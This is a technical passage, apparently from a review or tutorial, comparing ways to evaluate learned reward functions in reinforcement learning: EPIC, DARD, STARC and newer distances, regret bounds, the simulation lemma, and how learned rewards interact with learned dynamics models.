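The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. This requires a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each transition gets. The last step converts the correlation to a distance:

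D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation, so the distance stays the same. With equal weight on the four moves in the table, the EPIC distance is 0, whereas the raw columns would give 0.36.

In the choice between Safe and Risky, the reward depends only on the outcome: 4 for Safe, 10 for the goal and −10 for the pit. Canonicalisation therefore only subtracts a constant, and EPIC reduces to correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for rewards that depend only on the state. With equal weight on the three outcomes, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.124 for reward A, which gives the pit −100, and 0.113 for reward B, which gives it −2.

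These distances are almost the same, but the regrets are not. In the earlier examples, B has the higher regret when Risky's chance of reaching the goal is 0.6, and A has the higher regret when it is 0.9. EPIC distance cannot reflect this change because its formula does not include that chance. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. That may be a fair rule for large differences, but here it would favor B, which is the wrong choice at 0.6.

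### Choosing the coverage distribution

If the coverage distribution leaves out the pit, A and B both have a distance of 0 from the true reward, because they match it everywhere else. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show the same weakness in their point-mass maze. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the real goal.

| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward |
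|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

Random actions rarely reach the false goal, and the expert has no reason to go there. The mixture often gets around the wall and then wanders, so its data reveals the fault. Policies trained on Mirage had a mean true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward, so a user who relied on either of the first two distances would have been badly misled.

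EPIC was less sensitive to coverage for rewards that were not designed to make it fail. For the four learned rewards in the same maze, each distance varied by less than a factor of two across the three sources, and the ranking stayed the same. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

### What the distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret:

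G_r*( π*(r*) ) − G_r*( π*(r̂) ) ≤ 16 K ‖r*‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r*‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution, and K measures how well that distribution covers the two optimal policies. At every time step, K times the coverage probability of a transition must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition. For example, if an optimal policy makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some step and the coverage distribution gives it a probability of 0.01, K must be at least 50. If the coverage distribution gives that transition zero probability, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

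The bound holds under any transition function for which such a K exists. A score in one environment gives no such guarantee, but the bound is very loose. Uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 with 32 states and 4 actions. If γ is 0.95 and every reward is 1 or −1, a distance of 0.01 limits the regret to about 13,000, but the largest possible regret is 40. The bound falls below 40 only if the distance is below about 0.00003. Coverage closer to the two policies gives a smaller K, but finding those policies requires the planning that EPIC is meant to avoid.

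Skalse and colleagues also object to measuring the loss against ‖r*‖₂. Individual rewards can be large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return, so a loss that is small relative to ‖r*‖₂ may be most of the difference between those two returns.

A large distance between rewards does not guarantee high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and rewards do not depend on the action either, then every policy has the same return. Regret is therefore zero even for a learned reward that reverses the true one.

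### DARD: keeping to possible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it needs the reward for moving from any state to any other, including impossible moves. This is useful if the dynamics may change, because some of those moves may become possible. But a learned reward has no training data for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, a move for which the learned reward is likely to be arbitrary.

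Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a transition model to choose the states:

C_T(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. The rest of the procedure is the same as for EPIC. The last term can still involve impossible moves, since S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but these moves tend to be closer to possible ones.

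Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent heads for a goal while avoiding moving balls. The transition model there assumed constant velocities, so it was only approximately correct. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the transition model was the MuJoCo physics simulator. They repeated the calculations with neural networks trained to predict the next state. The table gives distances from the true reward, using a coverage distribution generated by random actions.

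| Reward | DARD | DARD with a learned model | EPIC | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bouncing Balls** | | | | |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Shaped copy, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| **Reacher** | | | | |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
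| Shaped copy, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The noisy shaped copy has the same optimal policies as the true reward under these dynamics, but EPIC assigns it a large distance from the true reward. On Reacher, EPIC also assigns a smaller distance to the reward learned from preferences than to the one learned from labels, although the policy from the preference reward did much worse. DARD ranks the two learned rewards correctly in both environments.

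The size of a DARD distance is much harder to interpret. In Bouncing Balls, the reward learned from preferences is four times as far from the true reward as the one learned from labels, and its policy earned 10% less. In Reacher, it is only slightly further, but its policy earned 60% less. Some of that loss may come from training, because the returns are unreliable. In Bouncing Balls, the policy trained on the true reward earned a return of 9.61, while the one trained on an ordinary shaped copy, which has the same optimal policies, earned 12.0.

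Errors in a learned model can also make a learned reward look better than it is, a problem that planning with T removes. On Reacher, with coverage from an expert, the distance of the reward learned from labels fell from 0.184 with the simulator to 0.143 with the learned model. Wulfe and colleagues traced this drop to small errors in the predicted states, to which the rewards were very sensitive. A benchmark that has the simulator should therefore use it.

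DARD is poorly suited to tasks with small time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal. In these tasks, all the moves it compares have nearly the same reward, so noise in the learned reward can dominate the result. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues note that impossible moves can still affect the distance. In their example, an agent cycles through three states whatever it does, and two rewards are zero on every possible move but differ on the impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

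### STARC: building in the environment

Skalse and colleagues' STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove both potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. S′-redistribution depends on the transition function, so these distances do too. One way to canonicalise a reward is

c(r)(s, a, s′) = E[ r(s, a, S′) + γ V^π(S′) ] − V^π(s)

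S′ is drawn from T(· | s, a), π is any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and V^π is its value under r. The result is how much better action a is than what π would do on average. The next steps are to divide each canonical reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the two:

d = ‖ c(r*) / ‖c(r*)‖ − c(r̂) / ‖c(r̂)‖ ‖

With the Euclidean norm, d ranges from 0 to 2. In the Safe and Risky example at a chance of 0.6, the true values are 4 for Safe and 2 for Risky. A random policy averages 3, so the canonical rewards are +1 for Safe and −1 for Risky. Reward A gives +19 and −19, which match the true rewards after dividing each by its norm. Reward B gives −0.6 and +0.6, with the signs reversed.

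| Chance of the goal | STARC distance of A | Regret of A | STARC distance of B | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the only choice is between two actions, a reward either ranks them correctly or reverses them, so the distance is 0 or 2. In larger environments, the distance is usually between these values.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. This condition is stricter than an EVD of zero, which requires only that the best policy for r̂ is also best for r*. In Gleave and colleagues' example, the learned reward that swaps Y and Z has an EVD of zero while X is within reach, but its STARC distance is positive because it ranks policies that go to Y or Z in the wrong order.

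Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Take the largest true return that an agent could lose by switching from one policy to another that r̂ ranks at least as high, and call it the worst-case regret. Then

L × range × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × range × d

The range is the gap between the best and worst returns under r*, and L and U are positive constants for the environment. The lower bound does not contradict Gleave and colleagues, whose point concerns arbitrary environments. In their example of random next states, every action is equally good, so all canonical rewards are zero and so is the STARC distance. The lower bound also doesn't apply to the EVD, which can be zero when d is large.

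Skalse and colleagues tested how well distances track regret in practice by comparing 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, using the regret measure described earlier.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean norm | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values as the norm | 0.873 |

STARC did best, but the environments were small enough to use the exact transition function, which suited it. The rewards were random or mixtures of random ones, so the results may not carry over to learned rewards. The choice of norm also greatly affected the results for other distances. With the least suitable norms, EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052.

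Estimating the distance from samples is harder. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but sampling noise inflates them. Anyone using a sampled distance should therefore include a shaped copy of the true reward as a control, as they should when evaluating by planning.

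### Newer distances

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address the case where the data include only a few of the transitions that EPIC and DARD need. They canonicalised shaped copies of one reward in a world with eight states. EPIC gave the same result for all the copies when every transition was available. The standard deviation of the results was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

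Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over states that follow one another in the data, and adds four terms to cancel the remaining shaping. In two 20-by-20 worlds, SRRD needed much less data than EPIC or DARD to identify shaped copies of a reward. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did almost as badly as a raw correlation. They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, and SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons. They prove an upper bound on regret for SRRD, but these experiments don't test how well SRRD predicts regret.

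One criticism of STARC is that it relies on value functions, which can take about as much computation as planning. This is a real drawback, but evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require searching for the best one, so a search that gets stuck cannot distort the distance.

Other recent papers choose the measure to suit the purpose. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines different distances for different uses of a reward. The distance for planning takes a transition model as input and is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the best action under the learned reward is also good under the true reward, and the strongest compares the full set of values.

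*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the two rewards rank a set of whole trajectories, because finding optimal policies in its environments is intractable. If the trajectories start in different states, shaping can change the ranking without changing the optimal policy, because it changes each return by an amount that depends on the starting state. Gleave and colleagues found a related problem when they correlated the returns of whole episodes, which gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

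### When the distance and the score disagree

The table compares the measures on faults described above. It assumes that the scoring planner is exact and that STARC uses the same dynamics as the score.

| Fault in the learned reward | Score under the true dynamics | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misranks outcomes that the best policy avoids (Y and Z) | Misses it | Detects it if the coverage includes them | Detects it |
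| Matters only under other dynamics (reward A at 0.6) | Misses it | Detects a difference, but not which dynamics make it matter | Misses it |
| False goal far from the usual paths (Mirage) | Detects it | Misses it if the coverage leaves it out | Detects it if calculated over all transitions |
| Arbitrary values on impossible moves | Correctly ignores them | Reports a large distance | Correctly ignores them |

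Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC alongside a policy's return. If the two disagree in a benchmark with exact planning, the regret under the true dynamics should be the main result, because it measures the return an agent would lose in that environment. The EPIC distance should still be reported, along with its coverage distribution and any transition model used to compute it.

If the distance is large but the regret is low, the evaluator has reason to look for faults that the best policy avoids. Planning under other transition functions will show which dynamics, if any, make those faults matter. If the distance is small but the regret is high, this suggests that the coverage has left out something important, so the evaluator should recalculate the distance with transitions from the policy that did badly.

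The lowest distance in a comparison may not be low in absolute terms. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, reports both EPIC distance and return for three small grids. On one grid, the reward with the lowest EPIC distance led to a return of only 82.3, where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. But that distance was 0.380, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, so the learned reward could still contain substantial errors.

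The return is less reliable if reinforcement learning is the scoring planner, because a small distance with a poor return may then mean that training failed. Comparing learned returns can help to tell whether it did. If the benchmark's true reward fails to capture the intended task, neither the distance nor the return will show it, because both use that reward as the standard. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example from tasks in which a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. A learned reward that copied the benchmark's reward exactly would have zero distance and zero regret, but it would still reward these behaviours.

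## When the true dynamics are unavailable or the whole system is being judged

Scoring a reward with the true dynamics requires writing those dynamics down or simulating them, which is possible for a grid world but not for a kitchen or a hospital ward. A reward that produces good behaviour only under perfect dynamics may also be of little use, because a deployed agent will often plan with a model learned from data.

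Evaluators who have a simulator can address the practical objection by testing the reward under both the true and the learned dynamics. Without a simulator, they need substitutes, all of which reintroduce some model or training error into the score.

### Crossing rewards with dynamics

The test needs four policies, one for each combination of reward (true or learned) and dynamics (true or learned). The same planner produces all four. Each policy then runs in the real environment, and the evaluator measures the true reward it earns.

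In the choice between Safe and Risky, the real chance of reaching the goal is 0.6. With a learned model that puts it at 0.9, and with reward A, which makes the pit ten times too deep, the true returns are:

| Reward used for planning | Planned with the true dynamics | Planned with the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 2 |
| Reward A | 4 | 4 |

Write G(r, T) for the true return of the policy planned for reward r with dynamics T. Then

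reward error = G(r*, T) − G(r̂, T)

model error = G(r*, T) − G(r*, T̂)

system loss = G(r*, T) − G(r̂, T̂)

interaction = system loss − reward error − model error

With exact planning, the reward error is the EVD. The system loss is what the deployed agent loses by using both the learned reward and the learned model. The interaction is the system loss minus the reward error and the model error, so it would be zero if the two errors added up to the system loss. For reward A, it is 0 − 0 − 2 = −2.

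Other combinations give different patterns:

| Learned reward and model | Reward error | Model error | System loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pit at −100), chance of 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B (pit at −2), chance of 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B (pit at −2), chance of 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Pit at −6, chance of 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A negative interaction can mean that the reward and model errors offset each other or that they cause the same mistake. With A, the exaggerated pit offsets the model's optimism, and the agent loses nothing. With B and the same model, both errors lead to Risky, but the agent can make that mistake only once, so it loses 2 instead of the 4 we would get by adding the losses from each error alone. The interaction is the same in both cases, so evaluators should publish all four returns.

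The last row is the best argument for testing the learned reward and dynamics model together, as they will be deployed. The reward penalizes the pit slightly too little, and the model slightly underestimates the chance of falling in. Neither error alone changes the agent's choice, but together they raise Risky's estimated value to 4.4, and the agent picks it over Safe.

The deployed combination's score isn't enough either. B with the 0.4 model earns the full 4, but if the developers retrain the model and it learns the correct odds, the return drops to 2. With A and the 0.9 model, correcting the reward would cause the same drop. The system loss is therefore the right measure for deciding whether to deploy a particular agent, but someone who wants to keep the reward and replace the model needs the reward error.

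Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) made a partial comparison of this kind in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, using a small real car that had to follow a track after a single demonstration. They learned a reward in simulation. The policy trained on it strayed from the track by 0.56 m on average, and a planner using the same reward by 0.37 m. The reward can't explain that gap, although the planner needed tuning by hand and the averages cover only the best five laps. When they learned the reward with the planner inside the training loop, the average fell to 0.17 m, which they attribute mainly to a better reward and value estimate. They didn't run a planner with the true reward, so these figures don't show how much error remained in either learned reward.

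### The simulation lemma

How accurate does a model have to be before it can stand in for the true dynamics? The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a worst-case answer. Take one policy and run it in the real environment and in the model, with the same reward, between 0 and 1 at each step. The two returns differ by at most

| G(π) − Ĝ(π) | ≤ γ ε / ( 2 (1 − γ)² )

Here ε is the largest total difference between the real and modelled next-state probabilities in any state. The effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of this horizon. The model can make an error at every step, and each error can change all the rewards that follow.

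Suppose the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so ε is 0.02, and γ is 0.99. The largest possible return is 100, and the lemma guarantees only that the model's figure is within 99 of the real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic, because the original proof can count more misplaced probability than there is. They prove a smaller bound:

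| G(π) − Ĝ(π) | ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / ( 1 − γ (1 − ε/2) )

This gives 49.7 in the example, and no smaller bound is possible. The error reaches that bound when an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state with zero reward. The real return is 100, and the model predicts 50.3. With γ at 0.9, the same model error could shift the return by at most 0.83 out of 10.

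Lobel and Parr also show that planning in the wrong model can lose twice as much return as the model's error in estimating a single policy's return, because the model can underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the planner chooses. In the crossed design, this bound applies to the model error, since both policies it compares are planned for the true reward. When the planner uses a learned reward, the bound covers only the loss of *learned* return, not of true return.

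These bounds use the model's worst error, but only errors that affect the tested policy matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a bound that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the one-step errors along the policy's path under the true dynamics.

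Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, infer rewards from a fixed dataset by planning in a learned model, a method they call Offline ML-IRL. They prove that the model's effect on their objective depends on its accuracy in the states and actions that the expert visits. A model can therefore be accurate enough to infer a reward but not to score it, because a policy that is optimal for a faulty reward may visit states and actions that the expert never did.

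### Substitutes for the true dynamics

The evaluator can fit a held-out model to transitions that neither the inference algorithm nor the deployed planner used. This model is less likely to share the errors that shaped the reward. The evaluator can also plan in one model and measure the return in another. A plan that exploits the first model's errors should then do worse in the second, unless both models share those errors.

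The two models may well share the same errors. If the same cautious drivers produced both datasets, neither model will have learned much about skidding. The survey gives a second version of the lemma in which the error also depends on how far the tested policy differs from the policy that collected the data. A held-out model is therefore least reliable for the rewards that most need testing. Collecting some of its data with the tested policies would help, where that is safe. The model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) notes that the guarantee needs to hold only for the policy under test.

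An ensemble of models gives some idea of the uncertainty. The evaluator plans and measures each reward's return separately in every model, then checks whether the ranking changes. For Safe and Risky, tests in models with chances of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 all show the fault in B and none in A, which is correct for the real environment. But tests in models with chances of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9 all show the opposite. Differing results are a good reason to distrust a score, but the results may match only because the models had the same gaps in their data.

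Many offline planners also use an ensemble of models to penalise actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Like other forms of pessimism, this penalty makes some of the planner's choices depend on the data when they would otherwise depend on the reward.

Trials on the real system remove the measurement error, because the policy runs under the real dynamics. But if the agent planned with a learned model, they give results only for the right-hand column of the crossed design. The results are also noisy, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points for 50 trials and a success rate of 80%.

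To fill the left-hand column on a real system, an evaluator would have to train a policy there by reinforcement learning, which may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. For example, in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained a standard algorithm on real robot arms as a baseline, with a hand-designed reward where one was available and a learned success detector otherwise. The algorithm also had demonstrations that included the expert's actions. It succeeded in 0% of trials on every real task, although it had learned a simulated block-pushing task reasonably well when given the exact state. If they had used this algorithm to score learned rewards with the same training budget, even a very good reward might have scored zero.

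### How model-based methods score their rewards

Researchers who infer rewards with a learned dynamics model usually aim to build a working robot or agent, so they seldom evaluate the reward separately. To judge the reward from their scores, a reader needs to know which dynamics they used for planning and where they measured the result.

In the first experiment of *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) used a learned dynamics model both to learn a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) and to evaluate it. A robot arm had to move an object to a goal position. They described each camera image by a few tracked points, trained the model to predict how those points move, and learned the cost function from one or ten demonstrations. They then measured how close the *planned* trajectory ended to the goal, according to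 the model. Their cost functions did much better than the two baselines, but this shows only that the cost functions work in the model used to learn them.

Part of the advantage over one baseline also came from the planner. It improves a plan by gradient descent with a fixed step size, so multiplying a cost by 0.1 makes each step a tenth as long, even though the best plan stays the same. The baseline had learned weights that were smaller but followed a similar pattern. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a different step size would have improved the baseline's result. Their own method had learned costs whose scale suited the step size used in its training.

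The second experiment measured the squared distance to the goal after the real arm placed a bottle on a shelf. The planner still used a learned model, but it used the same one for every cost function.

| Starting position | Constant weights | Separate weights for each time step | Smoothly varying weights | Plain distance to the goal (not learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start of the human demonstration | 40.99 | 6.12 | 4.26 | 26.96 |
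| Closer to the shelf | 3.61 | 3.53 | 4.40 | 15.76 |

This much better evidence shows that two of the learned costs guide this planner and model well from both starting positions, and the cost with constant weights from only one. The difference between costs could still depend on the model's errors or the step size, and testing one task from two starting positions can't establish how far the result generalises.

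In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) also planned with a learned model and measured the outcome in the real environment, a 3D game. People first explored the game for 160 hours to provide data for the model. A contractor then watched clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each, showing how good each moment was. The agent had to eat three apples without falling off a cliff. It ate two on average, while an agent acting randomly ate one. A standard RL agent trained on the true reward ate three, but fell more than 900 times while learning.

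The missing apple could be due to the learned reward, the learned model or the planner, which picked the best of 128 random action sequences. Comparison with the RL agent can't separate these causes, because the agent differs in all three. Because the environment was a game, Rahtz and colleagues could have planned for the learned reward using the game itself as the model. This would have shown how much of the shortfall disappeared with a correct model.

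That test would have needed some care, because the score depended on more than the learned reward. The contractor had rated moments by their distance from the nearest apple, so the best policy for that reward alone is to walk up to an apple and stand there. With only that reward, an agent with a better planner would probably eat fewer apples. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus of 100 for when the predicted reward suddenly drops from a high value, which usually means that the agent has eaten the apple. Their results support the combination of reward and bonus.

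The reward network had also been trained on images that the learned model produced. Real or simulated images might look different enough to make its ratings inaccurate, and it would then score badly with the true dynamics even if it had captured what the contractor wanted. That would be a fair criticism of a reward meant for general use, but not of one that will only rate that model's predictions.

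Zeng and colleagues came closer to scoring the reward separately. They mainly tested the output policies, in simulators of walking and running bodies. On HalfCheetah, they used the same expert demonstrations with three sets of transition data. The policy earned 63% of the expert's return with data from a mediocre policy, 76% with mixed data recorded while such a policy was learning, and 92% with data that included an expert's transitions. The transition data affect the model, which in turn affects both the reward and the policy, so these figures can't show which of the two improved.

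In a further test, Zeng and colleagues froze the reward learned with the expert transitions and used it to label every transition in the mixed dataset. They then ran MOPO, an offline planner that fits its own model and penalises uncertain predictions, on the labelled data. This is relearning with a learned model, and it shows that the reward can train a new policy on data other than those used to infer it. They report performance similar to running their whole method on the mixed data. If that holds for HalfCheetah, the same reward led to about 92% of the expert's return with one dataset and about 76% with the other, so most of that gap came from the planner's data rather than the reward.

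But the similar scores don't prove that the transferred reward is accurate, because offline planners can do well even with wrong rewards. Running MOPO on the same transitions with true, zero and random rewards would provide the missing controls.

The real-robot experiments of Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues are the hardest to interpret as tests of a reward, because their system learns an image encoder, a dynamics model, a reward, a value estimate and a policy all at once while the robot practises. After less than 40 minutes, the robot could pick up a block and place it in 82% of trials, which is impressive given that it had only seen recordings of the task. But that figure is for the best version saved during training, which they chose by testing the saved versions on the task. The final version succeeded in 68% of trials. On a block-pushing task, the best version succeeded in 100% and the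 final version in 62%. The drop could come from a worse reward or from any of the other components.

They also tested the policy without the planner. Early in training, the planner's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than the policy's, but once the reward had settled, the policy did better than the planner. The success rate for a saved reward therefore depends on which of the two chooses the actions. The predicted rewards also became less accurate further into the future, so a longer planning horizon would not necessarily give a fairer score.

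Testing this reward with the true dynamics would require saving the encoder too, since the reward takes the encoder's output rather than an image. A simulator would generate each next image, the frozen encoder would process it, and the frozen reward would score the result. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues built simulated versions of the pushing and placing tasks. Rewards trained in those simulations could be tested this way without the images changing in appearance between training and testing.
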